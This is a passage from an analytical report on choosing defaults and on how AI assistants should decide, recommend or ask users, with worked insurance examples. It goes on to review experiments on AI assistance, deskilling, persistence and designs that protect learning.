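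However, the rule leaves out the preferences of people who always stay with the default. Suppose the 40 employees in the last row of the table preferred plan A to plan B by $200, but not strongly enough to opt out of either. Plan B would still have fewer opt-outs, but it would be the worse default at every π. Goldin and Reck give three conditions under which the rule picks the best default when π is high: what people want clusters evenly around a single option, a default that is too high is as bad as one that is too low by the same amount, and people's as-if costs are unrelated to what they want.

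In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011) studied pension defaults under several explanations of why people stay with them, including procrastination, inattention and the cost of opting out. According to Goldin and Reck, they found that the best default was much the same under each explanation, so uncertainty about the cause was not a major problem. Goldin and Reck get the same result for ordinary defaults, but they attribute it to the limited set of policies compared. Bernheim and colleagues excluded extreme contribution rates because they were above the legal limit, and they didn't consider requiring people to choose, known as active choice. At the π of roughly 0.01 that they assumed in their estimates, active choice would have been better than the 6 per cent default in Goldin and Reck's calculations.

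A later paper makes a more general case for minimising opt-outs. For example, suppose people's ideal contribution rates are spread evenly on both sides of the default, and the harm a default does to a person grows with the square of its distance from her ideal. Someone with an as-if cost of $400 stays if the harm is less than $400. The harm to people who stay therefore ranges from zero to $400, but because it grows with the square of the distance, it averages a third of the maximum, or about $133. Each of them avoids a real cost of $400π, so the default does these people more good than harm if π is above one third.

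Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, show that this reasoning is approximately right under much weaker assumptions when the cost of opting out is small. The best default is then the one that minimises opt-outs after giving each person the weight

η · (1 − 1/(3β))

where η is her cost of opting out compared with the average, and β is how much weight she gives to later benefits when she decides, as a fraction of what they deserve. If present bias is the only thing that distorts her decision, β is the same as π. When β falls below one third, the weight becomes negative, and the best default is one that as many people as possible leave.

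Their answer changes when many people want exactly the same option, as with an employer's matching contribution, or when there are only a few options to choose from. The weight is then η, which is always positive, so minimising opt-outs is a good approximation even if people are badly biased. As opting out takes less effort, the only people who keep the default are those who wanted it anyway.

Bernheim and Mueller Gastell use an employer's short list of health plans as an example of a choice with few options. But the approximation would mislead the firm with 100 employees, because an as-if cost of $400 is enough to keep 70 of them in plan B although each would prefer another plan by $200. Active choice can therefore do a lot of good there if π is low. In simulations they report, their approximations remain a decent guide when costs are substantial, but that depends on how the costs compare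 with the differences between the options.

They also warn that such results apply only where the effort lies in carrying out a choice, for example by filling in forms, and not where it lies in deciding what to choose. The models assume that everyone who leaves the default ends up with her favourite option. But an employer can make people choose more easily than it can make them think. A woman who dislikes hard thinking might respond to a compulsory choice by ticking her old plan again, which takes hardly any effort and leaves her no better off. If half of the 70 employees did this, active choice would produce half the gain when π is low and half the loss when π is high.

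### Acting without knowing π

A designer who can't determine π still has to choose a policy. *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Naik and Reck, 2024) develops rules for a planner who doesn't know which of several views of a person's welfare is correct. The planner might be unsure, for instance, whether reluctance to leave a default is a bias or an unusual preference that deserves respect.

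Naik and Reck's first rule is to maximise expected welfare. The designer gives each view a weight and averages welfare across the views. When deciding whether to press the woman, only the average value of π matters, and equal weights on the two readings give an expected gain of $100. Naik and Reck note that the weights can represent beliefs about which view is correct or a moral judgement about how much each view should count. Both apply here because the disagreement about π is partly about what people feel and partly about which feelings matter.

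A designer may also prefer policies that have similar value on both readings. Pressing the woman gains her $300 on one reading and loses her $100 on the other. If the designer first reduces the effort to a quarter, she gains $300 on one and $200 on the other. Naik and Reck show how a risk-averse planner can count such disagreement against a policy, choosing between two policies with similar expected welfare the one whose value varies less between the readings.

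The second rule is for a designer who has no good basis for any particular weights. He decides which values of π are plausible, works out the lowest welfare each policy could produce within that range, and picks the policy whose lowest welfare is highest. If every value from 0 to 1 is plausible, pressing the woman loses $100 at worst, leaving her alone changes nothing, and reducing the effort to a quarter gains at least $200. Under this rule, he would therefore reduce the effort, or leave her alone if he couldn't reduce it.

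The effort can only lower her welfare, so the worst case is always the highest plausible π. A designer who considers everything from 0 to 1 plausible will therefore treat her as the value reading recommends. Someone who holds the limitation reading can fairly object that this caution is lopsided, because it protects the woman from an unpleasant evening but not from missing $300. The designer could instead ask how much he might regret each policy. Pressing her may leave her $100 worse off than if he had left her alone, but not pressing her may leave her $300 worse off. A designer who wanted to minimize his largest possible regret would press her.

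The worst-case rule is less extreme when the plausible range is narrow. In a simplified model of defaults, Naik and Reck show that a planner whose best guess favours active choice should still prefer a default near the middle of what people want if he is unsure enough of that guess. Under the pension results, for example, a firm whose best guess for π is 0.05 should require a choice if it is confident the guess is within 0.02 of the truth, since 0.07 is still below the threshold of 0.08. If the guess could be wrong by 0.05, π might be as high as 0.10, and the firm should use the 6 per cent default.

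The planner can avoid the problem if he knows which option is best for the person. In Naik and Reck's model, making that option the default is best however much the effort counts, because she gets what she wants and has no reason to opt out. An assistant that knew exactly what the woman wanted from her insurance could do the same.

### Whether to decide, recommend or ask

Usually the assistant doesn't know exactly what she wants. Suppose one of two new plans is right for her, depending on how she feels about changing doctors. The right one is worth $300 more to her than her old plan, and the wrong one is worth $300 less. The assistant can do one of three things:

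- It can decide for her. It picks the right plan 80 per cent of the time, and she does nothing.
- It can recommend a plan on one page and let her correct it. She acts as if reading the page costs $100, and she ends up with the right plan 90 per cent of the time.
- It can ask her a whole evening of questions about what she wants. She acts as if this costs $400, and she always ends up with the right plan.

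The table shows the expected change in her welfare from each approach. For instance, if the assistant decides, her expected gain is 0.8 × $300 − 0.2 × $300 = $180.

| | Formula | π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 180 | $180 | $180 | $180 |
| Recommend | 240 − 100π | $240 | $190 | $140 |
| Ask | 300 − 400π | $300 | $100 | −$100 |

Asking is best if π is below 0.2, recommending is best between 0.2 and 0.6, and deciding is best above 0.6. A designer who maximises expected welfare and thinks that π is 0.5 on average should have the assistant recommend a plan, though this beats the next-best option by only $10. A designer who follows the worst-case rule and treats every value of π as possible should have it decide. Here, treating the woman's aversion to effort as a value leads to the approach that involves her least, so she might have grounds to complain of paternalism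 unless she had asked the assistant to handle her insurance.

The rough comparison with the memory experiments put her π between one eighth and one quarter. If the designer trusts that range and follows the worst-case rule, he will recommend, which gains her $215 at the top of the range, compared with $200 for asking. At the middle of the range, asking gains her about $4 more than recommending. Neither choice would be a large mistake, so he has little reason to measure π more precisely for this decision.

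The best default also depends on how much is at stake. If the difference between the plans were ten times as large and the effort stayed the same, asking would be best at every π. If the difference were a tenth as large, asking would be best only for π below 0.02, and the assistant should just decide for π above 0.06. An assistant therefore needs a good estimate of π mainly for moderately important decisions, where the possible gain and the effort are similar in size.

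The best default also depends on how well the assistant predicts what she wants. Suppose it picks the right plan 95 per cent of the time on its own, and her corrections raise this to 97 per cent. Recommending then beats deciding only if π is below 0.12, and asking beats recommending only if π is below 0.06. As its predictions improve, deciding becomes the best approach for almost any π. But the assistant has to estimate its own accuracy correctly. If it estimates 95 per cent and the true figure is 80, it will decide for her in cases where she would have caught many of its mistakes by reading a single page.

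The figures for asking assume that she answers carefully. Yet she acts as if the questions cost her $400 for a gain of $300, so she wouldn't volunteer for them, and if the assistant insists she may click through without thinking. Suppose she answers carefully half the time. The other half, she makes no real effort and the assistant learns nothing, so it is right 80 per cent of the time as before. The expected gain from asking is then

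0.5 × (300 − 400π) + 0.5 × 180 = 240 − 200π

which equals the gain from recommending when π is 0 and is smaller at any higher value. Asking a whole evening of questions would then never be the best approach, even if the effort didn't count at all.

A single well-chosen question may do better than any of the three. Suppose the assistant asks only whether she would mind changing doctors, she acts as if answering costs $20, and her answer lets it pick the right plan 95 per cent of the time. Her expected gain is 270 − 20π, or at least $250. This is more than she gains from deciding or recommending at any π. It is also more than she gains from the evening of questions unless π is below about 0.08, even if she would answer all of them carefully.

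## What AI assistance does to how much people think

So far this report has treated the woman's reluctance to think as fixed, but an assistant can change it. Its advice affects how much she looks into a decision herself, and if it does her thinking for years, she may become worse at thinking or less willing to do it.

### Advice that stops a person from looking further

Suppose a new insurance plan has a 10 per cent chance of being worth $3,000 a year more to the woman than her old plan, a 30 per cent chance of being worth $1,000 more, and a 60 per cent chance of being worth $3,000 less. She can find out by spending an evening studying the tables, and she acts as if this costs her $400. Without an assistant she studies them, because switching only if the new plan is better gains her $600 on average.

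Suppose an assistant can tell her whether the plan is the $3,000 bargain, but nothing else. If it is, she switches. If it isn't, there is still a one in three chance that the plan is $1,000 better, but an evening studying the tables would gain her only $333 on average, so she keeps her old plan without looking. Her average gain is now $300, half what it was before, although the advice was true and she responded to it sensibly.

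The advice helped her on the value reading, because she lost $300 in gross value but saved $400 worth of effort, while on the limitation reading she just lost $300. At π = 0.75, the advice doesn't change her welfare. If the assistant could also reduce the effort of the remaining comparison to less than $333 worth, she would make the comparison, and her gross gain would return to $600.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study this problem in general. In their model, a person receives advice, decides how much more to find out, and then acts. She can investigate as much or as little as she likes, and the cost depends on how much uncertainty she removes:

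cost = Φ(μ) − E[Φ(ν)]

where μ is her belief before she investigates, ν is her belief afterwards, and Φ measures how uncertain a belief is. She chooses the investigation that is best for her after subtracting this cost. Let G(μ) be the average gross value of the choice she then makes.

Advice leaves her with one of several possible beliefs, which average out to the belief she started with. If G is convex, its average over these beliefs is at least as high as its value at the starting belief, so advice can't lower gross value. If G isn't convex, advice with only two possible messages can lower gross value for some starting belief.

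The insurance example is a simplified version of one of theirs, in which a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. The odds are the same, and the payoffs are those in the insurance example divided by 1,000. The doctor can choose how thoroughly to investigate, but she doesn't investigate at all once the AI has told her whether the case is severe. With the AI's advice, gross value falls from 0.364 to 0.300 (about 17.6 per cent), while net value rises from 0.120 to 0.300. The advice is an improvement if π is above about 0.26. However, the doctor makes the effort and the patient lives with the result, so the patient could object to the advice even if π were 1.

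Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers gross value when there are only two possibilities to distinguish, such as whether a plan is better or worse. The result depends on their assumption that investigating takes less effort when there is less left to find out. But insurance tables may take an evening to read however much the woman already knows. Suppose the new plan is equally likely to be $1,000 better or $1,000 worse, and the effort of reading the tables is always equivalent to losing $400. Without advice, she would read them and gain $500 on average, before subtracting the $400. If an assistant that is right 70 per cent of the time told her whether the plan was better or worse, she would take its word and gain only $200 on average.

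Advice can also misdirect attention. In another of their examples, someone sorts cases into three important categories and one routine one. When advice makes the routine category more likely, she starts to consider it and pays less attention to the distinctions that matter, although gross value falls by less than 1 per cent. Better advice doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because gross value can fall before it rises as advice becomes steadily more informative.

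If Φ is Shannon's measure of uncertainty, advice never lowers net value, so nobody has reason to object to it if aversion to mental effort is a value to respect. With a different measure, Chen and colleagues found a case where advice lowers both gross and net value. They assume that people draw exactly the right conclusions from what they learn, so someone who trusts an assistant too much would lose more than their model predicts.

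### How people perform once the AI is gone

To find out whether people lose skills by relying on AI, researchers usually let some people practise with it and others without, then test everyone without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues used this design to study high-school mathematics in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; final version 2025). According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

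Some students practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. The American public broadcaster KQED reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower on the test. Those who got hints solved 127 per cent more problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. The students who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal. Students who learned less because of AI could therefore have sincerely endorsed using it without knowing that it had this effect.

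In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied adults learning a skill at work. They asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. In a quiz afterwards, the developers who had used AI scored 17 per cent lower, a fairly large effect (0.74 standard deviations). On average they didn't finish the tasks significantly faster either, partly because some spent so long writing questions to the assistant.

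The result depended on how people used the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every participant and identified six patterns of use. In three of them, people kept thinking, for example by asking for explanations, and average quiz scores ranged from 65 to 86 per cent. In the other three, average scores ranged from 24 to 39 per cent. InfoQ, a software news site, reports that developers who asked conceptual questions scored in the higher range, while those who had the AI generate their code scored in the lower one. The high-scoring groups took 22 to 24 minutes and the fastest low-scoring group took 19.5, so the extra thinking added less than five minutes. These comparisons are only suggestive, because each pattern had about four people and participants chose how to use the AI.

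Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, also measured whether people gave up. In their first experiment, people worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model that gave the answer on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had worked alone solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. A wrong answer carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of unwillingness to try.

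That experiment probably exaggerated the harm. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved very few of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment, they tested people's ability beforehand, and the gap shrank. People who had been given AI solved 71 per cent of the problems, against 77 per cent for those who hadn't, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found clearer differences. The AI group solved 76 per cent of the problems and skipped 8 per cent, while the other group solved 89 per cent and skipped 1 per cent.

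In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people offered AI said they used it mainly to get answers. This group later solved 65 per cent of the test problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. The groups had done similarly well beforehand, but people who ask for answers may differ in other ways from those who ask for hints.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) found no clear harm from access to AI alone. Its 704 participants also practised fractions, and those who had an AI assistant got 62 per cent of the later test right, compared with 65 per cent for those without one. This assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer, and fewer than 40 per cent of the people who had it ever did. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss like the one Liu and colleagues found,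 but the result fits the others, in which the harm was greatest for people who had the AI do the work.

### Evidence from brains, platforms and hospitals

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), an often-cited preprint by Kosmyna and co-authors, adds little to this. The researchers recorded electrical brain activity in 54 people as they wrote essays. As *PAUSE* (2026) summarises the results, people who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain networks, felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered them poorly. Weaker activity is unsurprising when ChatGPT is doing the writing. A lasting effect would be more worrying. ChatGPT users did remain less engaged when they later wrote without it, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in that last session. In a published comment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues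 (2026) also criticise the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results and a lack of transparency about the procedures.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses observational data from a commercial learning platform, covering nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. The dataset is much larger than those from experiments. According to *PAUSE*, it includes 3.2 million interactions, and students began to spend much less time on the problems that AI could easily answer. They later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they remembered. Comparing problems that AI can and can't easily answer helps to rule out a general decline in effort as the explanation. FutureEd, an education think tank, notes that this is a working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed.

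These studies mostly concern skills that people were still learning. Maier and colleagues mention an observational study of experienced doctors. After some months of working with AI, the doctors found fewer growths in colonoscopies they did without it than they had before. That is closer to losing a skill, although other things may have changed during those months.

AI help can also improve learning. Pardos and Bhandari (*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics skills*, 2024) gave 274 people hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. Only the people with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those without help, though the two kinds of hints didn't differ significantly. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that AI help often leaves unaided ability flat or reduced,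 depending on how the help works, but that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments measure skill in small groups for short periods, while companies' usage records cover millions of people but don't show what they can do alone.

### Why lost skill matters on both readings

Suppose an assistant makes the woman's small decisions as well as she would, and spares her $50 worth of real strain a year. After five years, she faces a decision that nobody can make for her, such as whether to have an operation. Thinking it through would gain her $700. It would have taken $400 worth of effort if she had stayed in practice, but now it would take $900 worth, so she avoids thinking it through.

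On the value reading, the assistant saved her $250 over the five years, but she lost the $300 net she would have gained from thinking the operation through, so she is $50 worse off. On the limitation reading, sparing her the strain has no value, so she has lost the full $700. If she had only an even chance of ever facing such a decision, the expected result is a gain of $100 on the value reading and a loss of $350 on the limitation reading. Someone who holds the value reading must therefore count lost skill as a drawback, but may still think the assistant is worth using.

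The experiments don't show as broad a loss of skill as the one in this example. They tested people on the same kind of task they had practised, so they give no reason to think that handing insurance forms to an AI makes it harder to weigh up an operation. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes with the AI, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or grows with regular use.

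They suggest two ways AI could make people give up sooner. If an AI answers in seconds, people may come to expect answers that quickly, so their own work feels harder by comparison. People who never struggle with a problem may also not learn how much they can do alone. The first process would reinforce itself, because each time a person hands over a task, the next one feels harder. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes a similar cycle proposed for students, in which relying on AI weakens their abilities and so makes them rely on it more.

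The evidence that AI makes later thinking feel harder is weak. Liu and colleagues inferred this effect from skipping and didn't ask people how much effort they felt. Maier and colleagues did ask. On a nine-point scale, people who had practised with AI rated the effort of the test at 7.77, versus 7.57 for those who had practised alone. The difference is in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance.

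If the cycle is real, it also creates a problem for a preference learner. Suppose the woman used to switch plans when the gain exceeded $400, and after five years with an assistant she switches only when it exceeds $900. The learner might correctly infer that she now finds thinking more burdensome. On the value reading, that burden counts wherever it came from. But the assistant partly caused her new reluctance, so it is poor evidence that she wanted a life with less thinking. If the assistant responds by taking over more of her decisions, her threshold may rise again, and the learner will count this as further evidence that she wants to think less.

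Asking her whether she likes the help doesn't remove the difficulty. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which people preferred the more automated assistant because it was easier, although it did less for their thinking. Comparing her current choices with those she made before she had the assistant would be more informative.

In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose regularly testing people without AI. They would measure the rate at which a person's unaided performance changes between tests and treat a decline as a warning. They have tried this only in a computer simulation. For the woman, the tests would need to measure her willingness to think as well as her ability, and taking them would require some of the effort she wants to avoid.

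### When handing over thinking does no harm

Cognitive offloading means handing part of one's thinking to an outside aid, such as a note, a calculator or an AI system. Most of it is harmless. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) gives the example of saving passwords on a computer instead of memorising them. Maier and colleagues say that offloading can free a person's mind for other things and even improve her memory for new material. They distinguish this from offloading the work that a task is meant to train. A student who has an AI solve her fractions misses the practice she was meant to get, but the woman choosing an insurance plan isn't comparing plans for practice. If she never compares plans again and always has a reliable assistant, she may never miss the skill.

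Many tasks are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can do fractions, but a student who can't do them will struggle with algebra. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were writing code that an AI could have written, but someone has to notice when the AI's code is wrong, and the quiz tested that ability. Comparing insurance plans may also teach the woman enough to recognise a bad recommendation. A teacher can decide what a task is for when the learner is a child, but an adult usually decides for herself and may not know which skills she will need later.

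Guingrich and colleagues are more concerned about belief offloading, in which a person lets an AI form her beliefs for her. She adopts a belief because of what the AI tells her, acts on it, and keeps holding it. They imagine a newcomer to Cambridge who asks an AI where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. She keeps shopping there and gradually comes to see herself as the sort of person who shops there, although her own beliefs might have led her to the cheaper Aldi. The paper is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

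In the insurance decision, the woman loses little if an assistant reads the tables for her. But suppose it also assumes that a low premium matters more to her than keeping her doctor, and she accepts this and chooses accordingly for years. A learner would then infer from her choices a concern for premiums that came from the assistant. This is a serious problem if, as Thoma suggests, people often work out what they prefer only when they have to choose.

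### Making people think, and what it costs them

Maier and colleagues tested two ways of discouraging people from asking for answers. Some participants received feedback after every practice problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained how this affected their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding, but didn't tell them how much help to ask for next time. Others earned points for each correct answer: 10 if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value. Another group received both the feedback and the points.

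| Group | Practice problems where people asked for the answer | Test score | Effort in practice (1–9) | Effort in test (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% | 7.63 | 7.57 |
| AI only | 18% | 62% | 7.55 | 7.77 |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% | 7.24 | 7.52 |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% | 7.84 | 8.09 |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% | 7.51 | 7.70 |

Feedback roughly halved people's odds of asking for the answer to a given problem and raised their odds of getting a test question right by about half. It worked mainly by interrupting a habit. After asking for one answer, people asked for the next 70 per cent of the time without feedback and 56 per cent of the time with it. Both results narrowly passed the researchers' planned one-sided tests, but neither would have been significant under stricter two-sided tests. Feedback also only brought people back to about the level of those who had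 practised without AI.

The points had no significant effect on requests for answers or on test scores. They made people use the assistant less overall, perhaps including for guidance that would have helped them. People with points also reported more effort than people with feedback, in both practice and the test. If aversion to mental effort is a value to respect, points are the worst of the designs, since people felt more strain and learned no more. For the same reason, there is no case for points if the aversion is a limitation to correct.

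Giving hints before answers also protects learning, as the Turkish experiment showed, and commercial study modes use the same approach. But a person who gets only hints must do more of the work. Maier and colleagues mention a creative task in which an assistant that asked questions instead of supplying ideas preserved the quality of people's ideas but made the work feel harder. They also warn that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent, and that people can turn to another AI. An assistant like theirs, which starts with a hint but gives the answer on request, avoids most of these problems because it leaves the decision to the user and adds only a small obstacle.

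Users have to do more when a prompt requires a first attempt, because they are all expected to think before getting help, though they can satisfy the requirement by typing anything. Such prompts are one of the designs called cognitive forcing functions, which Maier and colleagues say can help people judge AI advice more critically. This gives people some protection against accepting bad advice, but it isn't the same as learning a skill. Most efforts to protect learning have instead changed what the assistant provides.

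If a student wants to learn fractions, both readings can support any of the three designs, because practice now should make later work easier as well as better. Feedback fits the value reading best, because it didn't increase the effort people reported. None of the designs makes much sense for the woman's insurance tables unless she wants to learn how insurance works.

A first attempt would still help with the part of the decision that depends on what she wants. If the assistant asks its one question about changing doctors before recommending a plan, the learner also gets a record of her view that the assistant hasn't influenced.
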